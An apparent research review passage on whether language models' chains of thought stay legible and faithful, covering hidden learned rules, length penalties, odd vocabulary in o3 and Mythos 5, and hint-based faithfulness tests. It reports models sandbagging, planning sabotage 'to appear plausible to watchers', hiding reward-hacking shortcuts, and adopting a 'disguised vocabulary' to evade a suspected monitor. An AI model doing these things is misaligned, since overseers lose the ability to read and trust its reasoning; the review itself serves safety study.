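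By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the original. It was still less accurate than the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. (They measure legibility by whether readers can tell right solutions from wrong ones, which isn't quite the same as whether readers can understand them.)

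It is hard to say how large the tax would be elsewhere, because the experiments used one fairly easy dataset with known answers. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions, and a much smaller one made training unstable. The researchers also think they may have overstated the tax, because they used one text as both scratchpad and explanation. A developer could instead leave the scratchpad alone and train a second model to turn it into a checkable proof. That would help someone check whether the answer is right, but it would do less for an overseer who wants to know how the model reached it, because training would have shaped the second text to satisfy a checker.

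### A rule the model learned and didn't state

Training can produce reasoning that reads well but omits the factor that decides the answer, which is harder for a reader to notice than illegible text. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on invented loan applications that listed age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked for an analysis and then a recommendation. The reward covered the format and the recommendation, where "correct" meant approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

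The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 44 per cent of responses, compared with 43 per cent before training, mostly where the model restated the application.

Nationality did change the rest of the reasoning. One applicant, aged 65, spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When the application listed him as Canadian, the model described the deficit as a minor concern and approved the loan. When it listed him as American, with everything else the same, the model described the deficit as a sign of financial strain and rejected him. Each analysis alone looks like an ordinary judgement about money, so a reader would have to compare the two to see the bias.

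The researchers then tried other rules, and the results fit the credit assignment described above. After training, the model mentioned an attribute as a reason more often if doing so had tended to go with right answers before training, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants who spend more than they earn. A model that mentions the deficit will normally count it against the applicant and get the answer wrong, so training makes that reasoning less common and favours chains that play down the deficit or dwell on a master's degree.

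Arditi and colleagues call their work preliminary. They used only one model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality, and the rules were simple enough for it to apply without writing out any steps. They expect complicated strategies to need explicit reasoning, but nobody knows how complicated a strategy must be before it does.

### Vestigial reasoning

Caleb Biddulph argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that the model keeps writing an analysis that omits its real criterion because changing the analysis wouldn't increase the reward. Early in training, the model happens to approve some Canadians after commenting on their income or job, and the reward reinforces the comments along with the approval. Meanwhile, the network learns to go straight from "Canadian" to "approve". Once it can do that, a chain that states the rule gets no more reward than one that doesn't,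 so the mix of chains stays roughly the same. Biddulph compares the leftover text to a vestigial organ. He advises asking why such chains were associated with high reward during training, without assuming that they help the model now.

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would do nearly as well if it had to answer without first writing out its analysis. Arditi tested this. When forced to skip the analysis, the model followed the rule 73.6 per cent of the time, or 81.3 per cent with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the model can usually follow the rule without written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

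This reading slightly overstates the evidence. With two options and evenly split applicants, a model that knew the answer 47 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed at random would also score 73.6. An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues is also evidence against it. They took 1,200 analyses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the analysis fixed and had the model recommend again. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the analysis when it was there. Nationality affected how the model described the applicant, and that description largely determined the recommendation. The model could partly do without the text, but used it more than "vestigial" implies.

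### Charging for length

One reader objected that a length penalty would probably remove useless text. Biddulph agreed, but worried that it might also teach the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. He added that it might leave no reasoning at all on a task as easy as the loan task.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to use such penalties anyway. A correct answer earns the same outcome reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, so models trained on outcome rewards can write thousands of tokens, which cost money to generate. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) lists many remedies, including the length penalty used to train Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut output by more than 70 per cent just by truncating long answers during training, and they also achieved higher accuracy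 than earlier methods by using a better training recipe. But Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length.

A typical penalty comes from *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a co-author:

> *R* = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(*s*))

Here *s* is how many standard deviations longer an output is than the average correct output for the same question, and σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct output gets a reward of 0.80 if it is of average length, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. The reward now depends on *z*, but only through its length. Words like "anyway" and "the" therefore slightly lower the reward for a correct output, as does any sentence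 that would help only a human reader.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore lists length penalties among the reasons to expect chains of thought to become less useful for oversight. The direct evidence so far is more encouraging. Feron and his co-author trained two small models on mathematics with a length penalty, then gave them multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, like the professor's note in the coat question. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often its output mentioned relying on the hint. For the most heavily penalised version, about 59 per cent of the improvement remained after they accounted for the shorter answers.

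An earlier paper had reported the opposite, but it counted any chain containing words such as "professor" as faithful. A model could pass that test by writing "the professor thinks C, but I should work it out myself" and then picking C. Feron and his co-author counted a chain as faithful only if it stated that the answer depended on the hint. By this standard, the earlier paper's own models also improved.

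The penalised model also cut some corners. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that had exactly one, the original model checked each word and was right 94 per cent of the time. The penalised model was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at a glance. All of these results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters whose reasoning was moderately compressed. The researchers couldn't shorten the reasoning further without breaking the models, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer applied more pressure for longer.

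### Style handed down from older models

Few reasoning models learn to reason without example chains, as R1-Zero did. To begin R1's training, DeepSeek sampled thousands of chains from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but R1 tends to write "I" because DeepSeek thought users would find it more engaging. The company acknowledges that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users" and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering.

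DeepSeek then repeated the process. It sampled chains of thought from a partly trained R1, dropped those with wrong answers, mixed languages or long paragraphs, and used the roughly 600,000 that remained to train both the final R1 and a family of smaller models. A model can therefore sound thoughtful because developers filtered the earlier model's reasoning before training on it. The filters selected for correct answers and readable text, neither of which shows that a chain reported what led to the answer. If a developer skips the filtering, the new model picks up the earlier model's quirks.

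Training data also affects how reinforcement learning changes the reasoning text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested reports that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes reasoning more monitorable in its early stages. It found that this sometimes happens, depending heavily on how varied the training data is and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found a similar dependence in chess. A model first trained to name the best move directly became the strongest player after reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. A model first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and its reasoning agreed with its moves.

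## What hard-to-read reasoning looks like

Chains of thought become hard to read in several ways. A model may abbreviate, slip into another language, use ordinary words in senses of its own, or get stuck repeating itself. One transcript can show all of these, but they don't give a reader equal trouble, and they may not share a cause. The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes several of them and sets out what might produce them. (1a3orn is a pseudonymous writer on AI.)

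### Shorthand

DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, begins long logic puzzles in more or less complete sentences and gets terser as it goes. It drops "is" and "are", omits the spaces after commas, and shortens names in the puzzle, such as "Dog" to "Dg". This could look like the beginning of an efficient private code, since DeepSeek trained the model with a length penalty.

The abbreviations don't save tokens, though. When 1a3orn later counted, "Dog" took one token and "Dg" took two. An abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, and the same passage written out came to 89. Nobody trying to save tokens would pick these abbreviations, but a person writing in a hurry might, and 1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating hurried human notes from its training text. This kind of shorthand is a nuisance, but a reader can learn it in a minute or two.

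A much more extreme case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Near the end of training, the model started its attempts at a card puzzle in plain language, but most of the long ones gradually became incomprehensible. Hyphens replaced the spaces, and skull emojis marked what seem to be dead ends.

A patient reader can still work out parts of it. The transcript includes "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL". This seems to mean that the puzzle has three spaces for parking cards, and that the model's plan fills them one at a time. Elsewhere the model finds that it would have to park four cards at once, and adds four skulls. The transcript also contains a German swear word and a long scream. The notation tracks the state of the game, but it is much harder to tell whether each step follows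 from the one before. The model typically went back to normal prose shortly before using a tool or answering a person, so someone who saw only the answers would not have known that the reasoning was hard to read.

Anthropic presents the card puzzle as an extreme example. Illegible reasoning appeared in a few training environments with long attempts, and it was worst in this one. The company describes the model's reasoning in general as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible passages. In an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions, an older Claude model scored Mythos 5's reasoning as clearly less legible than that of three earlier models. On a separate score for reasoning that would mislead someone about the final output, which is a rough measure of faithfulness, Mythos 5 did about as well as two of those models and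 better than the third.

### Words from other languages

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and later models do something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, a company that examines models for deception. In GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning, 0.55 per cent of tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5.

Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for the English ones. This seems true of an example from Mythos 5, which wrote "the .bak证明 original dead=7" while checking whether someone had tampered with its experiment files. The Chinese word is roughly "prove", so the sentence means that the backup file proves the original count was 7. A monitor that knows both languages can still understand most of it.

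Apollo also found that foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so a burst of them may be a useful warning sign. The measure is crude because it detects foreign scripts rather than foreign languages, so it would miss the German word in the card puzzle.

DeepSeek V3.2 also occasionally writes Chinese, although DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. In one chain, it wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters sound the same, and people who type Chinese phonetically confuse them easily. The model presumably learned the error from text they typed. This small piece of evidence fits 1a3orn's view that much of the strangeness comes from human text.

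### Ordinary words with new meanings

An English word that has changed its meaning is easier to miss than a Chinese character, which a reader notices at once. In one excerpt that 1a3orn quotes, o3's plan to sabotage a task includes the aim "to appear plausible to watchers", where "watchers" seems to mean whoever might be checking its work.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced how this usage developed in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 study for OpenAI. They looked at saved copies of o3 from one stretch of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and recorded what the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to. The model rarely used these words early on but used them more often later, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario it was working in, such as whatever was grading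 or overseeing it.

This is the most direct evidence of semantic drift so far, because it follows one model through one training run. But it covers only four words, which the researchers found only after extensive reading by hand, and it doesn't show how much of the rest of the vocabulary had shifted in meaning. The difficulty of finding these words is also a problem for oversight. In a task about merging spreadsheets, for example, "the aggregator" could mean a program in the task or whatever adds up the model's score, and the sentence would make sense either way.

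Some of the new meanings are quite loose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed GPT-5 correctly recognising that it was being tested but naming the wrong organisation as the tester, such as Redwood Research, a safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a false belief, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five test scenarios they focused on, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

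### Loops

The strangest passages from o3 repeat a small set of words with no visible grammar:

> But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade.

"Watchers" has a fairly consistent meaning in o3's reasoning, but "illusions" doesn't. In another excerpt, "(makes illusions)" appears in the middle of a sentence about the final reward, and no single meaning of "illusions" fits both passages. "Vantage" is used more consistently than "illusions" but less consistently than "watchers". In a passage about the risk that someone can "inspect vantage of conversation", it probably means something like a view or a record.

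A model can resume coherent reasoning after a repetitive loop, so an overseer who stops reading at the loop may miss important evidence. In one case, o3 had deliberately given wrong answers and then had to say whether it had done so. It repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then correctly reasoned that it had withheld its ability.

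### How common the odd words are

Most of these excerpts come from a 2025 study of o3 by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. Because excerpts can be cherry-picked, the researchers also compared how often each word appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. On a set of science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as on the web. In some tasks, "overshadow" was about 60,000 times as common.

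Ratios like these are large partly because the words are rare on the web. If a word makes up one in a million words there, 8,344 times that rate is about one word in 120. That would still be remarkable for "marinade" in a chemistry problem. It means the odd vocabulary was part of how o3 normally reasoned, even if the passages people quote are among the worst.

In the model's reasoning on alignment tests, "marinade" was 6,943 times as common as on the web, but it was even more common on the science questions. 1a3orn points out that a model using strange words to hide its thoughts should use them more in the alignment tests, where it might suspect that people would read its reasoning.

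### Six possible causes

Hiding is only one of six explanations that 1a3orn considers. Each makes predictions that an experimenter could check.

| Possible cause | What the odd text would be | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | A more efficient way to think | Removing the odd words hurts accuracy a lot, and their frequencies follow the pattern common to human languages |
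| Accidental by-product | A habit that happened to accompany success | Removing them costs little or nothing |
| Context refresh | Filler that pushes stale ideas further back in the text | They come in long blocks, and tool-using models write fewer of them |
| Deliberate hiding | Concealment from human readers | They are more common where the model expects a reader |
| Natural drift | A random walk away from English | Forcing plain English costs nothing |
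| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines getting in each other's way | They cluster on unusual questions and don't increase much during training |

The second explanation accounts for the word "anyway" in the coat question. The third is more surprising but reasonable. A hundred tokens of nonsense might help a stuck model drop the approach it had been repeating, much as a walk can help a person. The "going insane" passage fits this well, though one excerpt can't show that the loop helped.

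1a3orn finds deliberate hiding hard to believe, because outcome-based RL offers no obvious mechanism for it. Anthropic has since reported a case in which several copies of Mythos 5, working on mathematics problems, accidentally ended up sharing a workspace and started killing each other's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to switch to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This doesn't explain "marinade", but it shows that a model can try to disguise its wording when it believes something is reading its reasoning, even without training that directly rewards the disguise.

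These causes can combine. A word might first appear by accident, persist because the break it provides is useful, and later acquire a meaning.

### A faulty server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested whether illegible text helps a model reach its answer. The researcher cut chains off at the point where they became illegible and made the model answer, and accuracy fell by 53 per cent. The abstract concludes that the illegible parts contribute to performance. But cutting a chain short also removes any good reasoning that would have come afterwards, so the drop can't all be attributed to losing the illegible text.

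The data for R1 had a worse problem. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and found its reasoning perfectly readable, and so reran that part of the study in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The rerun changed only the company hosting R1. It kept the same code, the same 100 graduate-level science questions with three attempts at each, and the same model to grade the text.

In the rerun, the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain scored above 5, whereas 29 per cent had scored above 7 in the original study. R1's share of wrong answers also fell, from 40 to 29 per cent overall and from 78 to 48 per cent on the questions where the original chains had been least legible.

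The most likely explanation is that the first company had set the model up incorrectly. nostalgebraist calls the result "token soup", text that looks almost as if it were drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. One chain includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Token soup appears in final answers as well as in reasoning. o3, by contrast, keeps returning to the same few words.

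The original author found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper's evidence doesn't support some of its claims. So the finding that R1 often reasons illegibly describes how R1 ran on one company's servers. The author still finds some of the other results interesting, and makes a fair point about the accuracy figures, which is that illegible text could help a model more than no text but less than legible text. The rerun compared illegible text only with legible text.

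### Does training on outcomes make meanings drift?

Without the R1 result, the argument is mostly about how to interpret o3. Schoen thinks outcome-based RL makes the meanings of words drift unless a developer acts to prevent it. Schoen expects enough words to shift that people will lose evidence of misbehaviour they could otherwise have read, but doesn't expect a new language to appear from nothing.

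The saved copies of o3 are the main evidence. Schoen also cites R1-Zero, whose reasoning DeepSeek had to clean up before it released R1, and the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder for people to check. Schoen gave another example in a comment beneath 1a3orn's typology, quoting Meta's report on CWM, a coding model. Gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes less common early in training. But it can increase again later, when some attempts that contain gibberish happen to succeed and training reinforces them.

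Schoen instead links the loops to OpenAI's safety training. Before that training, o3's reasoning already had the new vocabulary but little of the extreme repetition. The repetition seems to have increased as the model learned to imitate examples of reasoning about safety rules, which Schoen had not expected. If this explanation is right, the most famous passages from o3 are poor evidence about outcome-based RL.

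1a3orn and nostalgebraist think that o3 is an outlier. nostalgebraist has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and several other model families, and reports that all of it is much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and have probably had more reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist finds even R1-Zero much more readable than o3. If strange reasoning emerged by default, some other developer should have got it by following a simple recipe and not worrying about legibility.

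On this view, the starting point of reinforcement learning matters a great deal. A model that first learns from example chains in clear English may have no reason to stop using it. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained later models on o3's reasoning and that they inherited its habits. If so, o3, GPT-5 and their successors count as one piece of evidence rather than several. 1a3orn also accepts that models may give words like "watchers" a specialised sense, but regards this as the kind of jargon people invent all the time.

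Neither side can settle the matter by comparing companies, because they disclose little about what they do to the reasoning text. Claude's reasoning might be readable because a good starting point was enough, or because Anthropic trained on the reasoning, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic says that technical errors exposed the reasoning to the training signal in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes. Schoen therefore doesn't count a readable model as evidence for either side if its training history is undisclosed.

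nostalgebraist objects that this makes the claim impossible to refute. An illegible model supports it, and a legible one must have had some hidden treatment. It isn't even safe to assume that hidden treatment makes reasoning easier to read, since o3's safety training apparently did the reverse. Schoen replies that imitating safety examples and rewarding reasoning that looks good are different kinds of pressure, with different effects. That is a reasonable distinction, but the objection still has force. If readable models don't count against the claim, then unreadable ones with equally obscure histories shouldn't count for it.

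The evidence from within single training runs is better. The o3 checkpoints show that drift can happen before safety training, but a single run can't show that drift is the default. Mythos 5 makes it harder to treat o3 as an isolated case. It comes from a different company, whose earlier models were known for readable reasoning, yet its language still collapsed in a few environments late in training. This happened only on long attempts, and the result resembled a card player's notes. So starting from readable reasoning may keep most, but not all, of a model's reasoning readable.

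### An experiment that could settle it

A developer could test the two views by making two copies of a single pretrained model and training only one on a modest set of reasoning examples in clear English. Both copies would then go through the same long course of outcome-based RL. Nothing in that training could directly target the reasoning text, which rules out rewarding its language, filtering it or accidentally showing it to a grader.

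At regular intervals, readers would say what particular words referred to. The sample should include randomly chosen words, because the o3 study tracked only words that someone had already noticed. If Schoen is right, both copies should keep drifting. If 1a3orn and nostalgebraist are right, the copy that started in clear English should mostly stay there. The developer would need several runs of each copy, since a habit like using "anyway" can spread by chance in a single run. The developer should also repeat the runs with a length penalty, which might produce shorthand without changing any meanings.

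The developer could easily add two tests. It could test the explanation of the loops by giving some of the finished copies safety training and counting the repetitions before and after. It could also test whether the odd words help the model reason by replacing them with a plain paraphrase partway through a chain and letting the model continue. This is a fairer test than cutting the chain off, though a model may also do worse simply because the text no longer looks like its own.

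The main difficulty is scale. A small model whose reasoning stayed readable after a short training run would be weak evidence about o3, and few organisations can afford to train a large model for long.

### Can older models still follow the topic?

In 2025 the alignment researcher Fabien Roger forecast that older models would still understand the topics of nearly all reasoning text, which is easier than following every step. The forecast looks right on the evidence so far. More than 99 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in Latin script, and the foreign words often made sense in context. Even the least readable parts of the card-puzzle transcript are obviously about cards.

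Anthropic also had two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, summarise several hundred thousand of Mythos 5's training transcripts, and researchers used the summaries to look for surprising behaviour. In a separate test on mathematics and physics problems, a judge model looked for a known route to the solution in Mythos 5's reasoning. It found one about as often as it did for earlier Claude models.

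A monitor can sometimes work with hard-to-read reasoning if it can identify the topic. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* points out that in OpenAI's comparison of model families, o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people admired for its readable reasoning. A monitor looking for a plan to cheat can still find it among many odd words like "marinade" if the plan is in the text.

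But even if Roger's forecast holds, an overseer could still miss what matters. An older model might correctly report that a passage is about an aggregator and some totals without realising that the model that wrote it was working out how to raise its own score.

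## Testing whether the written reasoning is faithful

Nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, so experimenters change one thing and see what else changes. Some add an influence to the prompt, such as the professor's note in the coat question, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the influence. Others edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

A chain can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The chain with the false net rise of 5 per cent never mentions the professor, so it fails a test of admission. But if an experimenter changes its 84 to 76 and the model then answers A, the model was using the text, even though the text omits where the 84 came from.

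### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's chain of thought mentions a known influence on its answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answers formed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

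In April 2025 Anthropic announced a larger version by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions on a broad range of subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), using six kinds of hint. Four were fairly neutral: someone's opinion (such as a Stanford professor's), an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern marking one option, and invented metadata containing the answer. The other two suggested misconduct: grading code that gave the answer away, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use what it found there.

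The researchers counted how often the chain mentioned the hint in cases where the hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. With hints like the one about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41 per cent and R1's was 19. Chains that omitted the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

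### How to count a switch

Models sometimes change their answers by chance. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that this happens about 1 to 5 per cent of the time, while the hints in that study changed 10 to 30 per cent of answers. If a model switches to the hinted option by chance, the hint had no influence for the model to report, but a simple count would still include the case as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance switches are spread evenly across the options.

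Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to an option that the model hadn't chosen. With the hint, 240 answers move to the hinted option, and 40 move to one of the two remaining options. The hint didn't point to those two, so chance seems to send about 20 answers to each option, and about 20 of the 240 probably moved by chance too. That leaves 220 for the hint. If 55 chains mention it, the raw rate is 55 out of 240, or 23 per cent, and the corrected rate is 55 out of 220, or 25 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of answers moves to the hinted option, a share *q* moves to some other option, and there are *n* options, then

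> corrected rate = raw rate ÷ (1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*))

The correction works less well when the hint is right, as some of Chen and colleagues' hints were. A model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt regardless of the hint, so chance switches are concentrated on the correct option. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) measured this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 GPQA questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

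An example shows how much that matters. Suppose a model is given correct hints on 100 questions it got wrong. Sixty answers become right, 10 move to other wrong options, and 10 chains mention the hint. The correction removes 5 of the 60, so the rate is 10 out of 55, or 18 per cent. But if about 31 of the answers would have come right anyway, as in METR's rerun, the hint was responsible for only 29, and the rate is 34 per cent. The published rates for correct hints are therefore probably too low, though wrong hints don't have this problem.

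### Hard questions, and hints that pay

Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. This does not contradict the argument from necessity, which holds that hard tasks should force a model to write out its reasoning, because the harder questions did not make the hint harder to use. A model can read "the answer is A" just as easily when the physics is difficult, so it had no more need to write about the hint than before.

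The researchers also tried to raise the mention rate by training Claude with outcome-based RL on difficult mathematics and coding problems. They expected this to make Claude rely more on its chain of thought and therefore mention what it was using more often. The rate rose early in training, by a relative 63 per cent on MMLU and 41 per cent on GPQA, then levelled off at 28 per cent and 20 per cent respectively.

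In their last experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, which made following the hints a form of reward hacking. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in more than half of the test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. In one example, the model had to choose which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish and never mentioned the hint.

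This resembles the loan-approval study, where training also rewarded a simple rule and gave the model no reason to state it. Both are good evidence that a chain of thought can omit a well-practiced shortcut. They are weaker evidence that it can omit cheating the model has to work out, such as writing code that fools a particular test.

### The same test in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, excluding the visual pattern, which few models followed. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

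Higher scores since 2025 don't necessarily mean that models have become more honest. When Young retested R1, it scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the test by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, a possibly updated copy of R1, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement. At least two of these are differences in the test rather than the model.

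The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether each chain depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor said", and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three models. The two methods disagree even about which hints the models admit to most often:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
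|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. This is likely due to the flaw found in the work on length penalties, where a chain of thought could mention the professor without any indication that the opinion influenced the answer.

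Models may also be more likely to acknowledge a hint when it is misleading. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A correct hint is easier to leave unmentioned because it doesn't conflict with the model's own working.

The result also depends on whether the reader checks the reasoning or only the final answer. A rough keyword count by Young found words about the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young reads this gap as systematic suppression. A milder explanation is that someone answering a quiz question doesn't usually list what they considered. Either way, a customer who sees only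 the answer will miss most mentions of the hint.

The most recent of these tests includes closed models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models GPQA questions that they could usually answer correctly, and put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. All eleven followed the tag more often than they chose the same option without it. They measured how often a model followed the tag without acknowledging it, over and above that baseline. The excess was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. (Outsiders usually get only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, so some of those omissions could be the summariser's.)

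Dhoot and colleagues also ran the test on four saved stages of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The stage trained to imitate example chains followed hints most often, but it was also the most open about doing so. It would derive the right answer, write that the planted one was different, and state that it was going with the planted one anyway. The next stage was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, a method related to RLHF. It followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to rework the problem until it reached the hinted answer and present the result as its own. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers didn't restore the openness. The test covered one model family and one set of questions, but it provides some of the only evidence of a model becoming less open about its reasoning at an identifiable point in its training.

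### Is it a fault to leave something out?

nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that omission is a weak charge. (The post predates the work by Chen and colleagues and responds to the research of 2023.) Any decision of interest depends on a huge number of factors. People leave most of them out when they explain themselves, because they aren't aware of some and would need far too many words for the rest. Nobody concludes that human explanations are worthless, so it is odd to hold a model to a standard that no explanation could meet.

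That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete account, but it works less well against the hint test. Removing the hint changes the answer, so the hint isn't one of a thousand small factors, and someone who asks why the model chose C wants to hear about the professor first.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, develop the reply with experiments on three small models. They first reproduced the usual finding, with at least 80 per cent of the relevant chains failing to mention the hint. They then replaced each of the same chains with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time, and up to 60 per cent, so those chains had influenced the answer. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether the answer it gave without a chain changed. For one model, at least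 half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed this answer when forgotten.

They also found that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without ever mentioning the hint. In Claude's cosine problem, for example, the later steps used the 0.8 that came from the user's answer. So an overseer can learn that the written reasoning affected the answer and still not know whether it gave the real reason.

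They also argue that the omissions reflect tight token limits. They sampled many chains for each question and computed the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached about 90 per cent for Google's gemma-3-4b-it at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or a visual mark, more samples hardly raised it.

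The 90 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can score about that high while mentioning the hint in only 13 per cent of its chains. At that rate, the chance that all sixteen chains omit the hint is 0.87 to the power of sixteen, or about 11 per cent, so at least one mentions it 89 per cent of the time. The result does suggest that the model can mention the hint and sometimes will. But an overseer usually has only the one chain that led to the action.

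### Editing the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known tests of the other kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

Researchers cut each chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer with what was left. If the answer is already fixed before the reasoning starts, cutting the text won't change it. They also inserted mistakes. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole population has at least four, which is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. The researchers changed the 24 to 20 partway through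 the chain and let the model carry on. It worked out 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. So it followed the altered text to a wrong answer, even though the right figure was still in the question.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The scores in the middle columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or added a mistake.

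| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without and with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
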